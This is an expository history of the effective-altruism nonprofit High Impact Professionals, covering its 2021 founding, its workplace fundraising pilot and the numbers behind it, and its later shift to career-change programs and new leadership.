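# High Impact Professionals: its founding in 2021, its leaders and how its work changed

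## The founding in 2021 and the first plan

High Impact Professionals (HIP) is a small nonprofit that helps people with established careers do more good, mainly by changing jobs or giving away part of their income. Devon Fritz and Federico Speziali founded it in 2021. Its executive director is now Nina Friedrich, who has a doctorate in mathematics from Cambridge and later worked as a strategy consultant, according to *Nina Friedrich*, a profile by Giving What We Can, a charity that promotes donation pledges. Fritz (2026), in *Announcing The High-Impact Professional's Playbook*, names three main products. The Impact Accelerator Program (IAP) is a six-week group course in which professionals plan how to have more impact and begin to carry out the plan. The Talent Directory is a database of professionals from which organisations can recruit, and the HIP Pledge Club encourages people to pledge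 a share of their income to effective charities. HIP is cause-neutral, meaning that it does not favour one problem over others. Giving What We Can's *High Impact Professionals* lists health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks among the areas HIP serves. HIP put its core team in 2025 at the equivalent of 1.6 full-time employees, plus a large network of volunteers.

The founders first wanted to help people who expected to stay in their ordinary jobs. HIP turned to career changes only in 2023.

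### How the incubator chose the idea

HIP grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement work at charities or research groups, or would like to. Others earn to give, which means they keep or take a well-paid job to donate much of the income. For example, a banker might give a third of each year's salary to malaria charities.

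The idea for HIP came from Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator that now belongs to Ambitious Impact (AIM). The incubator connects would-be founders with ideas, training and funding, according to the EA Forum's *Ambitious Impact*. It had focused on areas such as global health and animal welfare, partly because results there are easier to measure. For 2021 it added "EA meta", its name for charities that help indirectly, for instance by giving career advice or raising money for other charities.

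Charity Entrepreneurship's staff began by interviewing about 40 experienced members of the movement for *What Areas Are the Most Promising to Start New EA Meta Charities*, including people from 16 organisations and eight current or former leaders of local groups. The most frequent complaint was that the movement's organisations work out things like management training and good office practice by trial and error when they could ask outside experts. Many interviewees also thought there were too few respected ways to take part, and that people heard too much advice to compete for a handful of jobs at EA organisations. Asked what new charities should concentrate on, 34% said money, 26% ideas and 23% talent. A typical question drew around 35 answers, so money led talent by only about four people.

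The incubator planned to use this material to write short reports on about ten ideas and more detailed ones on the best. Savoie and Agarwalla (2021) announced the three chosen ideas that January in *Why EA meta, and the top 3 charity ideas in the space*. One was an organization that would search for neglected causes, and another would offer short courses in scarce skills. The third, "earning to give +", became HIP.

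The plus sign meant that professionals would bring management practices, communications strategies and decision-making methods from business into the movement, and take fundraisers, donation matching and EA ideas into their workplaces. Savoie and Agarwalla argued that no organisation had ever been devoted to supporting people who earned to give. They also thought this path could absorb large numbers of people, which mattered in a movement with few jobs to offer, and would make the movement less insular. The last two points address complaints from the interviews.

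But they worried about meta charities in general. A meta charity can encourage more meta work and never reach anyone who needs help. It can also rely on what they called vanity metrics, such as whether people liked an advice session, when it should measure whether those people then acted differently.

### The founders and the seed grant

Charity Entrepreneurship normally picks ideas first, then looks for people to carry them out. For earning to give +, Savoie and Agarwalla wanted co-founders who had earned to give, had built communities or run events, and could teach others how to talk to colleagues about EA.

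Speziali fitted that description closely. He was earning to give, and at his startup, a winner of the 2019 Swiss Top Startup Award, he had set up payroll giving and hosted two fundraising events. Together these brought in more than $40,000 for charities that the movement favours. (Elsewhere in the same announcement HIP credits about $40,000, over two years, to the fundraising events alone, so how much the events themselves raised is a little unclear.)

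In *Devon Fritz*, a first-person profile on the effective altruism movement's website, Fritz calls his twenties "the lost decade". He worked as a software engineer, reached his financial goals by his early thirties and felt aimless. After moving to Germany, he volunteered with aid groups during the refugee crisis. He found the nonprofit sector too slow, but few companies worked on problems he cared about. In 2016 a friend suggested an effective altruism conference in Oxford, which led to his first job in the movement, at Founders Pledge, a charity that asks entrepreneurs to commit part of their wealth to good causes. He was its chief technology officer and managing director for Germany for more than three years, during which the team grew from 6 to 50 people and the value of the pledges reached $2.5 billion. He is now chief operating officer of Ambitious Impact, the parent of the incubator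 that trained him.

The two went through the incubator's 2021 program. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Presenting* (2021) reports more than 2,000 applications for that round and 27 graduates from 16 countries, who had two months of intensive training. The program produced five new charities, which shared $537,000 in grants. HIP received $100,000, enough for its first full year. New charities for farmed shrimp and for laying hens received the same amount, and Training for Good, which took up the idea of short courses, received $175,000. Part of the money came from the incubator's Seed Network, a group of professionals who donate, the kind of people HIP hoped to find more of.

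### The case in the launch post

Fritz published the announcement on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 19 October 2021, according to the EA Forum's *High Impact Professionals (organization)*. In it, High Impact Professionals argued that few organisations helped the largest group in the movement. According to recent surveys of the movement, over half its members worked in the private sector, and earning to give was the most common career choice, receiving more than a third of votes. Among these people, 55% wanted to donate more, and over a third wanted to volunteer their time.

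The 2019 survey (Rethink Charity, 2019) asked which broad paths people planned to follow and let them tick as many as they liked, so "career choice" is too strong a term for what it measured. Of the 1,877 who answered, 709 (38%) ticked earning to give, 688 (37%) ticked work at an EA organisation, and 219 ticked both. A reader of the launch post later added newer survey data, in which people reporting for-profit careers in earning to give made up only 15% of respondents but gave nearly half of recent donations. HIP's core audience was therefore probably much smaller than "more than a third" suggests.

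The same survey also found that many of the people HIP had in mind as donors and volunteers would have liked a different job, which did not fit the first plan. When Rethink Charity asked how people would like to become more involved, the most common answer, chosen by 58%, was a career in a cause area that the movement favours. Even among those planning to earn to give, 57% chose such a career, while 69% chose giving more.

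HIP argued in 2021 that there were not enough such jobs. It cited a forum post that implied 47 to 124 rejected applicants for each role at an EA organisation. That range rests on one post, but the survey gives it some support. In the survey, 607 respondents had applied to or planned to work at an EA organisation without ever having worked at one, while only 207 currently had such a job. If most applicants would be rejected, a respected way to contribute from outside would spare them some frustration. It might also reduce what the movement calls value drift, the gradual loss of a person's commitment to doing good.

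HIP also argued that having many small donors could make charities less dependent on a few large donors. In a survey of 29 meta organisations, most strongly wanted more varied sources of funding. HIP argued that closer ties to business would bring tested practices into the movement, and hoped they would give it a more solid reputation among outsiders.

### Whom HIP wanted to reach, and how

The launch post defined the target group as members of the movement who saw their main path to impact as lying outside their day-to-day work. It called these people "HIPs", a usage that invites confusion with the organisation. The first commenter asked for examples, real or invented, and the founders supplied several:

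- a lawyer or web designer who offers services to charities for free
- a banker or consultant who earns to give
- a successful entrepreneur who mentors growing charities
- an employee of a startup or large technology company who hosts fundraising events or gets the employer to match donations

None of these people needs to change jobs, but they have little else in common. The banker might want tax advice and the web designer might want an introduction to a charity that needs a better website, so the plan is broad.

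The founders based the rest of their plan on community building and matchmaking. Community building meant holding meetups, talks and conferences and supporting existing workplace groups. Professional networks such as EA Finance and the EA Consulting Network were short of resources and did not always know of one another, and the founders wanted HIP to be the place where they met. Matchmaking meant acting as a "switchboard operator" between professionals and the organisations that could use their skills, influence or money.

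HIP planned three areas of work based on these foundations: donations, collaboration and workplace altruism. Under donations, it would help people give more or give better, through employers' matching schemes, advice on where to donate, salary negotiation or a better-paid job in the same field. Under collaboration, it would help charities work out which tasks to hand to outsiders, then find professionals willing to do them. Workplace altruism covered projects inside companies, such as fundraising events, donation matching and paid time for volunteering. Charity Entrepreneurship reported that another organisation, Training for Good, would also teach salary negotiation, in a course for people earning to give that would open in November 2021, a month after HIP's launch.

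Two people could not do all of it at once, and the founders did not intend to. They wrote that the biggest form of waste is to build something nobody wants, and planned cheap trials in the first year before expanding anything. There were to be three:

- **Fundraising events:** help professionals host them at their own companies.
- **Matchmaking:** connect professionals with charities and with other members of the movement, so that skills and experience could pass between them.
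- **More effective donations:** increase what people give, for instance through tax planning or employers' matching schemes.

High Impact Professionals started with fundraising, mainly because many people donate at the end of the year and an October launch left just enough time to reach them. Two other reasons were Speziali's record at his startup and the experience of One for the World, a charity that had run similar events for two seasons with some success.

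### How the founders meant to test it

For its first pilot, HIP listed four assumptions in order, each of which mattered only if the one before it held. The method comes from startups, which check that a problem exists before they build a product.

| Stage | What had to be true | Position at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The problem is real | Professionals want more impact and more engagement | HIP treated this as settled by the incubator's research |
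| 2. The solution fits the problem | Fundraising events increase hosts' impact and engagement | A main question for the pilot |
| 3. The product delivers the solution | HIP can help people host events that succeed | A main question for the pilot |
| 4. The model can last | Enough people will host events, without much help from HIP | Not a main question for the pilot |

The first row is open to some doubt. The incubator's research on the idea included a cost-effectiveness analysis and interviews with experts, community leaders and people who earned to give, and the surveys gave similar results. But interviews and surveys mostly record what people say they want. They don't show whether a consultant who would like to do more will stand up in front of colleagues and ask them for money. The pilot was the first real test of this.

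HIP planned to record how many events took place, how many people came, how long each event took to organise and which charities received the money. It would also ask hosts how engaged they felt, which is close to the kind of measure Savoie and Agarwalla had warned about. The most important number was the total of counterfactual donations, meaning money that charities would not have received without the event. It is also the hardest to establish, because some people who give at a company fundraiser would have given anyway, and HIP did not explain in its launch post how it would estimate their share. HIP did not set a pass mark for the pilot in the post either, and kept its detailed goals for the year in a separate project proposal.

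### What readers asked

Readers welcomed the plan, and one hoped it would make earning to give "cool again". Another, who had worked on a similar project some years before, suggested a knowledge base of arguments that persuade employers to support effective charities. The same reader also suggested a scheme in which a person works for one organisation in exchange for a donation to another.

HIP's audience remained the least settled point. A second commenter responded to the request for examples by describing what different users might want from HIP. One example was a mid- or late-career professional who wanted to use their personal network to help EA organisations, and another was an employee who wanted to start an EA group at work. The commenter invited the founders to add their own examples, but they did not do so in the thread.

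A reader named Nathan described losing tens of hours to applications for EA jobs. The founders replied by citing the 2019 survey, in which 29% of respondents said that too few openings suited them and 23% said that EA jobs were too hard to get. They suggested their own path as part of the solution because it had room for many people. This would have helped someone content to contribute without an EA job, but in 2021 HIP had little to offer someone who wanted one.

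Another commenter asked how HIP fitted in with 80,000 Hours, the movement's best-known source of career advice, and whether it filled a different need or the same one. The founders did not reply under the post, but the incubator's research and HIP's definition of its audience suggest that the need was different. Many people the incubator interviewed said that new career organisations had benefited when 80,000 Hours spelled out what it would and would not cover, because this showed them where the gaps were. HIP was for people who had already chosen a career and meant to keep it, whereas 80,000 Hours advised people on which career to choose. The distinction became much less clear in 2023, when HIP decided that work on talent was more promising than corporate fundraising and started two programs to move professionals into new roles.

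## Workplace fundraising and professional groups, 2021 to 2022

HIP ran its first pilot in the last weeks of 2021, when members of the movement at eight companies asked their colleagues to donate to effective charities. *Fundraising Campaigns at Your Organization* (High Impact Professionals, 2022) estimates that the pilot raised about $240,000 in counterfactual donations. On average, the organisers spent 20 hours on each campaign and HIP spent another 5 helping them.

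One company accounted for most of the money. The average campaign raised $30,000, but the median was $3,900, and when HIP left out the largest campaign, the average fell to $4,000. The largest campaign therefore raised about $212,000, and the other seven raised about $28,000 between them.

HIP also wanted to know whether hosting would make people feel more engaged. In interviews afterwards, the organisers reported feeling slightly more engaged, and some had found colleagues who were sympathetic to the movement's ideas. HIP had planned to record attendance and which charities received the money, but it left both out of its results. It also didn't report how many of the eight campaigns would have gone ahead without its help, so the $240,000 is an estimate of what the campaigns added, and HIP's own contribution could be much smaller.

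### The hourly rate

HIP's headline figure was $786 in counterfactual donations per hour of work. This is lower than its other figures suggest, since $240,000 from eight campaigns of 25 hours each is $1,200 an hour. HIP described the $786 only as the ratio of money raised to time spent. It probably calculated an hourly rate for each campaign and averaged the eight rates, which gives a small campaign as much weight as a large one.

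The other numbers fit this reading. HIP reported an average of $343 an hour without the largest campaign. For all eight to average $786, the largest must have raised about $3,900 an hour, so its $212,000 would have taken about 55 hours. That is long but believable, since HIP put the usual range at 6 to 42 hours for organisers and 2 to 10 hours for its own support.

| | All eight campaigns | Without the largest |
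|---|---|---|
| Average raised per campaign | $30,000 | $4,000 |
| Hourly rate reported by HIP | $786 | $343 |
| Total money divided by total hours | $1,200 | roughly $160 to $190 |

(The last figure is an estimate. The lower end assumes that every campaign took 25 hours, and the upper end that the largest took 55.)

The choice of average matters because HIP compared fundraising with direct work, the movement's term for a job that does good in itself, such as one at an effective charity. HIP assumed that a year of direct work is worth between $100,000 and $1 million in donations, which came to about $290 an hour. By that measure the campaigns were 2.7 times as effective as direct work, and HIP pointed out that they stayed ahead, at $343 an hour, even without the largest. But dividing the money from the seven smaller campaigns by the hours they took gives a figure well below $290. It would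 reach $290 only if the largest campaign had taken about half of the pilot's 200 hours.

HIP had deliberately chosen a high value for direct work to avoid favouring fundraising in the comparison. The career advisers at 80,000 Hours had used $100,000 a year, and warned that the true value might be ten times higher or lower. At that rate, about $50 an hour, even the small campaigns are worth more per hour than direct work. HIP recommended fundraisers as a "seasonal side gig" and did not suggest that anyone leave direct work to run them all year.

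### Doubts about the numbers

Most readers congratulated HIP, but several questioned how much eight cases could show. Sean Lawrence pointed out that readers could learn little from HIP's range for the hourly rate, $7 to $3,100, except that the results varied widely or that there were few of them. Speziali agreed that more data would help, and attributed the spread to the heavy tail of the distribution, in which a few very large gifts make up most of the total. HIP had also written in the post that donations usually follow this pattern, so a larger set of campaigns should include some big successes.

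That is reasonable, but one big success in eight campaigns is a poor guide to how often big successes happen. If a campaign like the largest happened once in fifty tries, the average would be about $8,000 per campaign instead of $30,000.

David Reinstein, another commenter, pointed out that HIP had mislabeled its ranges as confidence intervals, which would show how far the average might be off. The ranges actually showed how much results varied between campaigns. Reinstein's rough calculations from HIP's graphs also gave very wide confidence intervals, so the correction did not make the average look more certain.

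When Jack Lewars asked how HIP had chosen the companies, Speziali replied that the pilot was small and that HIP had worked mainly with people at companies already in its network, along with some who had approached it. These hosts were probably keener and better connected than the people HIP would have to recruit later, so their results may overstate what a larger program could achieve.

The weakest part of the estimate is the share of donations that people would have made anyway. HIP called its approach "quite conservative" but did not explain it. In October 2022 Vasco Grilo asked what share of the total HIP had counted as counterfactual, and mentioned a model with a best estimate of 19.6%. Nobody had answered three weeks later. At 19.6%, the eight companies' staff would have had to give about $1.2 million for $240,000 to be counterfactual. That seems like a lot for a pilot of this size,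 so HIP probably assumed a much higher share.

### Plans for the 2022 season

High Impact Professionals (HIP) wanted to support 30 campaigns in 2022, almost four times as many as in the pilot. It published a step-by-step guide for organisers and offered them individual help. It advised them to run a campaign near the end of the year, ideally when staff receive bonuses or raises, and to finish before people leave for the holidays. It also urged organisers to donate first and tell colleagues how much they had given. In one campaign that HIP's team had taken part in, all the organisers announced that they were giving away their $3,000 year-end bonuses, and a colleague then gave away his whole bonus too.

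This advice makes the counterfactual share harder to estimate. An organiser who already gives regularly might have donated that bonus without any campaign, and HIP did not explain how it treated organisers' own gifts in its 2021 total.

Other charities were approaching companies as well, and for the 2022 season HIP joined two of them in a shared offer. An employee could fill in one contact form and choose among three kinds of event:

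- **A talk by One for the World:** 40 minutes on effective giving and 20 minutes of questions, with a $10 donation to a charity of each listener's choice as an incentive to attend.
- **A campaign run by the employee:** HIP supplied its guide, training and staff time.
- **A workshop or Giving Game from Giving What We Can:** in a Giving Game, a group reads about several charities and votes on which one should receive a sum that Giving What We Can provides.

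The partners also planned to pool their results and see which format worked best. One for the World had already given about 60 talks, which raised $600,000 in one-off donations, or $10,000 per talk. That is well above the median in HIP's pilot but well below its average. The figures are not directly comparable because HIP counted only the money it judged counterfactual.

HIP also looked for employers that match their staff's donations. *Top companies for donation matching* (High Impact Professionals, 2022) ranked the 30 companies that would match the most per employee each year. At the Intermec Foundation, for example, an employee who gave $30,000 could direct another $150,000 to charity. Dan Wahl, who helped compile the list, built a tool that searches a user's LinkedIn contacts for people at companies with generous schemes, so that the user can send them a short message asking them to donate.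 Speziali acknowledged in the comments that some employers match gifts only to certain charities, which might not include those the movement prefers.

HIP does not appear to have published results for the 2022 season, so it is unclear how close it came to 30 campaigns.

### Groups at companies and in professions

Alongside fundraising, HIP supported groups of effective altruists (EAs) who shared an employer or a profession. In March 2022, *Companies with the most EAs and those with the biggest potential* (High Impact Professionals, Fritz and colleagues, 2022) examined where such groups had the best chance. It ranked the top 30 organisations by how many of their people had joined an effective altruism group on LinkedIn, and marked which had an active workplace group, which were setting one up and which still needed an organiser. It estimated that there were 40 to 50 active groups across all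 employers and professions.

The method took little effort but was rough. Someone can join a LinkedIn group without feeling part of the movement, and many people in the movement never join one. Some of the team's counts matched figures from group organisers, but in other cases the true number was two to three times as high. One reader wrote that the method would miss some employers, including their own. Another knew of more than 40 committed members in the UK Civil Service, which was not among the 30. A third asked what share of each company's staff the counts represented, a fair question since a very large employer will have some members by chance alone.

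The study at least gave HIP a list of places to look for organisers. One reader used the comments to recruit for a new group at Tesla.

In June HIP published a directory of the groups. *New Resource* (High Impact Professionals, 2022) described it as a way for professionals to find a group or notice that their company lacked one. HIP asked each organiser for permission before listing a group, and many had not replied, so the directory left out many groups that HIP knew of. One commenter pointed out that the EA Forum already had a page for online groups of every kind. *A Summary of Profession-Based Community Building*, which Lawrence posted that December, referred readers to the directory for professions that his list did not cover.

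HIP published an estimate of what its fundraising campaigns achieved, but not of what the groups achieved. Groups are harder to assess because their main effect may be that someone stays interested in the movement or changes jobs years later. A friendly group at work might also keep people in a job that does less good than one they could move to. HIP was already giving some help with such moves. In March 2022 it included career changes to EA organisations among its programs, though by June it described its focus as groups and workplace initiatives.

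### The Future Fund grant

In May 2022 HIP received $320,000 from the Future Fund, more than three times its seed grant, according to the EA Forum. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) describes the fund as a philanthropic body that aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund had opened in late February, about three months before the grant.

The fund's money came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried had founded to give most of the profits away. This made FTX the largest example of the earning to give that HIP wanted to encourage. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned, and Wikipedia's article *Earning to give* notes speculation that charities might have to return donations linked to the company.

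No public source appears to record how much of the $320,000 the fund paid out, whether HIP had to return any of it, or whether the collapse affected HIP's plans. The EA Forum's entry on HIP uses the word "received", but its editors last changed it in July 2022, four months before the bankruptcy, so it does not establish whether HIP had the full amount by November. HIP stayed open, and in 2023 it started its programs for people changing careers.

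In *All of Devon Fritz's Comments + Replies*, Fritz argued that FTX's collapse had shown the movement needed more varied sources of money, so that an organisation's survival would not depend on one or two large funders. HIP had made much the same argument in favour of small donors when it launched.

### Why HIP moved on

Fritz gave his fullest explanation two years later. On 24 October 2024, according to the EA Forum's *Earning to give*, a forum user called defun asked whether the movement should have a charity devoted entirely to earning to give. Fritz replied that he and Speziali had looked into supporting people who earn to give, but that he had become more pessimistic because there were fewer of them than he had thought and they gave less. He had hoped to find perhaps 500 people giving $100,000 or more, and now guessed that there were about 50. If he meant yearly donations, the group's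 implied giving fell from at least $50 million a year to at least $5 million.

He added that the movement already knew most of these 50 donors and that they were doing about as much good as they could, which left little for HIP to improve. He also doubted that outsiders would become large donors, since many committed members gave fairly small sums. He still thought the area deserved some cheap experiments.

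This explains why HIP gave up on large donors better than it explains why the workplace campaigns ended. Those campaigns raised money from colleagues, most of whom had probably never heard of earning to give, and could succeed without turning anyone into a large donor. If HIP's 2021 figures are right, the average campaign was a good use of time. HIP may have ended the campaigns because so much depended on finding another company like the one that raised $212,000, though it does not seem to have given this as a reason.

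In the same thread, defun described a need that HIP had hoped to meet in 2021. He had been giving 10% of his income until a more ambitious donor persuaded him that he could do much more. He was looking for a job and felt sure that other software engineers in the movement would help him, but he had no easy way to find them. He suggested a charity, staffed by one or two people, for those who already gave at least 10%, and thought networking would be one of its most valuable services.

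By then Speziali had argued for a different way to find large donors, an incubator program that would help members of the movement start companies and pledge part of the proceeds. He expected these founders to pledge more, and to choose more effective charities, than entrepreneurs persuaded to pledge after they had succeeded.

HIP stopped updating its lists of workplace and professional groups and later took them off its website. Friedrich then posted the last version on the EA Forum on 29 October 2025. In *Sharing Our Archived Workplace & Professionals Groups Overview*, HIP explained that it had shifted its focus to structured programs for mid-career professionals and lacked the capacity to keep checking the entries.

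The archived lists contain 14 workplace groups, six of them at consulting firms, and 41 professional groups, including ones for geoscientists, athletes and accountants. Two of the professional entries, both for psychologists, link to the same Facebook group. The contact address for the groups at Alphabet, McKinsey and Microsoft was HIP's own. HIP warned that many entries were probably out of date and invited others to use the lists as a starting point for a new directory.

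## The move to career changes and a new director, 2023 to 2024

HIP's founders had set out to help people who meant to keep their jobs, but in 2023 they opened two programs for people who wanted new ones, the Talent Directory and the Impact Accelerator Program (IAP). HIP later explained that it had started with corporate fundraising, tried several strategies and found that "on the margin, talent holds the most transformative potential today". In other words, HIP thought that effective organisations would gain more from extra skilled people than from extra donations.

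### The evidence for the change

HIP does not appear to have published a comparison of talent and money. Its evidence came from the new programs. Five people changed careers through the IAP's pilot in 2023, and by late 2024 HIP knew of 12 people hired through the directory. These results suggest that the programs could work, but they do not show that fundraising would have achieved less.

Weak fundraising after the pilot may better explain the change. In August 2023 Charity Entrepreneurship credited HIP's campaigns with a little over $280,000 in counterfactual donations. The 2021 pilot had raised about $240,000 of that, so campaigns since then, including the 2022 season, had apparently added only about $40,000. HIP had hoped for 30 campaigns in 2022, but ten would have raised that much at the average for the pilot's seven smaller campaigns. HIP does not seem to have mentioned this when it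 explained the change, but a second season without a very large gift would have made fundraising look much less promising.

The same profile gives HIP's early estimates for the new programs. HIP valued the directory's benefits at $92,000, or 2.7 times its cost, and the IAP's at $130,000, or 1.6 times its cost. Those ratios imply costs of roughly $34,000 and $81,000. Part of the IAP's benefit was a forecast, since HIP expected the program to move one or two senior people into high-impact roles and generate at least $10,000 a year in donations. There is no comparable ratio for fundraising, but HIP's staff had spent only about 40 hours helping with the pilot campaigns, so the 2021 ratio was probably far higher than 2.7. The case for switching therefore depended on whether fundraising could repeat its first-year results and how far the new programs could grow.

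In *How to use your career to help the world* (2026), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, Fritz said that most people contribute more through their talent than their money, unless they donate something like millions a year. In an undated forum comment, he wrote that he had heard several times from big funders in AI safety that every project worth funding had money and that the field lacked good people. He added that he was not very involved in AI safety, and in another comment he pushed back on the idea that "all the good stuff gets funded". Fields probably differ in how much they need talent or money, so a shortage of people in one field gives limited support to the case for a cause-neutral program.

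### How the Talent Directory works

The directory grew out of the FTX collapse. In *A job matching service for affected FTXFF grantees*, HIP invited people who had lost expected Future Fund money and now needed work to fill in a form about their background and availability. Depending on what each person agreed to, HIP would suggest roles, pass their details to hiring organisations, or list them on its website. Five months later, a reader asked how many people had found jobs. HIP replied that it didn't know because it had received no feedback, and that it had prioritised new features over a costly survey.

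On 22 December 2022 HIP opened a similar form to anyone in the movement who wanted to work at a high-impact organisation. In *Sign up for our Talent Directory* (2022), it said it especially wanted working professionals, whom it considered less visible to the community. Partners could use candidates' details only for recruiting and not share them, and candidates could withdraw consent at any time.

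The directory opened on 21 April 2023 with about 600 candidates and more than 20 organisations using it. According to *Talent Directory for EA Hiring Managers/Recruiters and Job Seekers* (2023), recruiters could apply for access to a password-protected version with more candidates and features than the public one. They could filter candidates by cause area, years of experience, availability, time spent engaging with EA, and the number of staff or amount of money they had managed. HIP also kept separate lists of people who wanted to join a board, volunteer or find a co-founder.

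By June 2023 the directory had over 750 professionals and over 100 organisations, and by August it had over 900 professionals and over 120 organisations. HIP knew of at least two people who had found high-impact roles through it by then. The 12 confirmed hires in late 2024 were also few for a directory that passed 3,000 professionals that year, although HIP expected the true number to be higher because not everyone reported back. Family Empowerment Media, a charity that runs radio campaigns on family planning, hired two people through the directory, which it called its top source of "high-quality candidates".

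### Inside the Impact Accelerator Program

HIP announced the course in spring 2023, in *Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals* (2023), and the founders led the first round from 29 May to 7 July. They wanted people who had worked for at least a few years outside EA organisations and had thought about doing good, but had not yet done much about it. HIP wanted participants to act, whereas existing EA courses mostly served students and concentrated on learning.

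Each week participants spent 1.5 to 2 hours working alone, reading about impact and doing a task, such as applying to volunteer, or donating to an effective charity and discussing why. They then met online for another 1 to 1.5 hours. The first two weeks reviewed the main ideas of effective altruism, and the next two covered ways professionals can have an impact. The last two dealt with whatever was holding each participant back, and HIP based some of the material on barriers that applicants had named when they applied.

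The main product was an impact plan, a personal list of goals and steps towards them. HIP wanted everyone to finish with a good answer to the question "What do I do next?" and to have taken the first steps. In June 2023 Fritz said that participants used the weekly meetings to discuss progress on the plan, and also took part in a "mastermind session" about their current barriers.

Fritz told Clearer Thinking that during one week of the course, each participant takes a turn in the "hot seat" and talks through a problem with the group. Many bring up imposter syndrome, the feeling of being less capable than one's colleagues and having got in by luck. Fritz does not think a 45-minute conversation cures it, but he has seen the conversation help the listeners, who notice that someone with an impressive résumé has the same doubts and begin to question their own.

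Fritz also recommends a weighted factor model, a spreadsheet for comparing options. A person lists possible jobs, scores each on factors such as impact, fit and salary, and gives more weight to the most important ones. Fritz has found that the job that scores highest is usually the one people would have picked anyway. If so, many of them lack confidence or someone to hold them to a decision, and a group can provide both. It also means some would have made the same move without the course, but later.

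HIP revised the course for 2024. The table compares the first round with the summer 2024 round, as advertised in *Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals* (2024).

| | First round, 2023 | Summer round, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual work each week | 1.5 to 2 hours | 2 to 3 hours |
| Group session each week | 1 to 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Leaders | Fritz and Speziali | Members of HIP's team and community |
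| Starting point | The ideas of effective altruism | Participants' values, strengths and weaknesses |
| Final stage | Overcoming barriers | Carrying out the plan |
| Other support | A mark on the participant's directory entry | The same mark, one-to-one sessions, possible extra sessions and group meetings after the course |

The new version took about an hour more each week and was more clearly about careers. Its closing question was how a participant could have the most impact "with my career", whereas the 2023 version had treated donating and volunteering as steps in their own right. In 2023, HIP had promised to publish its materials and what it learned about the barriers people faced. When a reader asked for the materials in 2024, HIP said it was seriously considering a wider release.

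### A neighbour with a similar program

Successif, which began in May 2022 as EA Pathfinder, offered this kind of help before HIP did. It gave mid-career and senior professionals workshops, mentoring, peer support and introductions to employers. When Successif introduced itself on the EA Forum around June 2023, a reader asked how it related to HIP.

Fritz answered that the IAP overlapped with Successif's work, especially on peer support and barriers, but that the directory mostly did not. He suggested that Successif could use the directory to find candidates. As he understood it, Successif put most of its resources into AI and longtermist work, which prioritizes the long-term future, while HIP was cause-neutral.

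Successif replied that it had started with career advice while HIP, as far as it knew, was working on fundraising and workplace groups. It said it could not yet tell how HIP's new programs would differ from its own, but it did not address that description. Successif listed a broad range of cause areas, including climate change, animal welfare and global health. Of 102 people it had advised, 44 had expressed interest in global health and development and 38 in AI safety. But it was also raising money for a separate AI program, so Fritz may still have been right about where its resources went.

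### Growth in 2024 and the first pledges

The IAP's pilot had 19 participants in four groups. Five participants changed careers, at least twice as many as HIP had forecast in August 2023. This was encouraging, but people who sign up for such a course are already more likely than most to change jobs.

HIP expected about 130 participants over 2024 and described this as growth of 6.5 times, but that compares a whole year with a single pilot round. The last round of 2024 had about 50 people, 2.5 times the size of the pilot. HIP later put the year's total at 122.

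HIP returned to promoting donations in July 2024, when it started the Pledge Partnership, later the HIP Pledge Club, as an improvement to the IAP. The partnership encouraged people to take Giving What We Can's 10% Pledge, a lifelong promise to donate at least a tenth of their income, or a Trial Pledge for a limited time. The IAP was a natural place to ask for pledges because HIP had reported in May that its alumni gave more than 7% of their salaries on average, so many would not have had to raise their giving much to reach 10%.

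### The founders leave and Friedrich takes over

Both founders stopped running HIP during this period, but no public source appears to give the exact date or the reason. They led the IAP's first round, and in August 2023 Charity Entrepreneurship still listed both of them in a team of three.

Speziali had turned to other work by 14 March 2024. On that date, *AIM (CE) new program* (Baas, Speziali and colleagues, 2024) announced Founding to Give, Ambitious Impact's program for future company founders. Speziali saw the program as a way to find large donors. Participants had to promise to donate at least half of whatever they personally earned above $1 million from selling their company. Speziali answered readers' questions on the program's behalf, but the announcement does not include his job title.

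So Speziali went back to raising money soon after HIP had decided that talent was worth more than money. Fritz made an exception for very large donors, so the two positions are compatible if founders give as much as hoped. Ambitious Impact estimated that founders would donate an average of $1 million a year each, with a median of $130,000. It based this estimate on the assumption that 40% of graduates would get into Y Combinator, a leading startup incubator. One reader called that wildly optimistic, and Speziali conceded that it might be, at least at first.

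Fritz became chief operating officer of Ambitious Impact, though public sources again do not seem to record when. He seems to have since left. When Clearer Thinking introduced him in February 2026, it said he had "most recently" served in the role, and Ambitious Impact now appears to list someone else. Some profiles still give chief operating officer as his current job.

Nina Friedrich was executive director by late 2024. HIP does not appear to have said publicly when it appointed her or how it chose her. She had a background in software engineering and in consulting, where she specialised in negotiations. Giving What We Can says she leads the IAP and sets HIP's strategy. The only other employee was Clark Wisenbaker, the director of operations.

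### The appeal for 2025

Late in 2024, HIP said on the EA Forum that its money would last until February 2025. It had raised $680,000 by August 2023, including $200,000 that Charity Entrepreneurship attributes to Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. That $200,000, the seed grant and the Future Fund grant add up to $620,000, so the $680,000 probably includes at least some Future Fund money, whether or not HIP was able to keep it.

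High Impact Professionals offered donors three budgets, each for 12 months:

- **$136,000** would keep the two existing employees.
- **$191,000** would add a director of programs after six months.
- **$232,000** would pay for that director for the full year.

HIP expected 35 career transitions in 2025 on the smallest budget and 50 on the middle one, but gave no separate target for the largest. Each transition would cost about $3,900 on the smallest budget, and the 15 extra transitions on the middle one would cost about $3,700 each. By these forecasts, HIP could grow without becoming less efficient, but they assume it could find enough good participants and suitable roles would exist for them.

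### Are there enough jobs?

Tony Gao doubted the second assumption. In a comment on HIP's page on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, Gao wrote that more people seemed to want high-impact jobs than there were jobs to fill. Gao argued that nobody would want to donate to a charity that already had more money than it could use, and asked whether HIP wasn't also subsidising something already in oversupply.

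HIP had made much the same point at its launch, when Speziali gave the scarcity of EA jobs as a reason to do good while working elsewhere.

Friedrich replied on the same High Impact Professionals page that organisations still struggle to find exceptional people, especially for mid-career and senior posts. The best candidate is often much stronger than the next, so one more excellent applicant can matter even when there are plenty of others. She added that participants don't have to compete for existing jobs. They can start organisations, found companies in order to donate, advise others or join boards.

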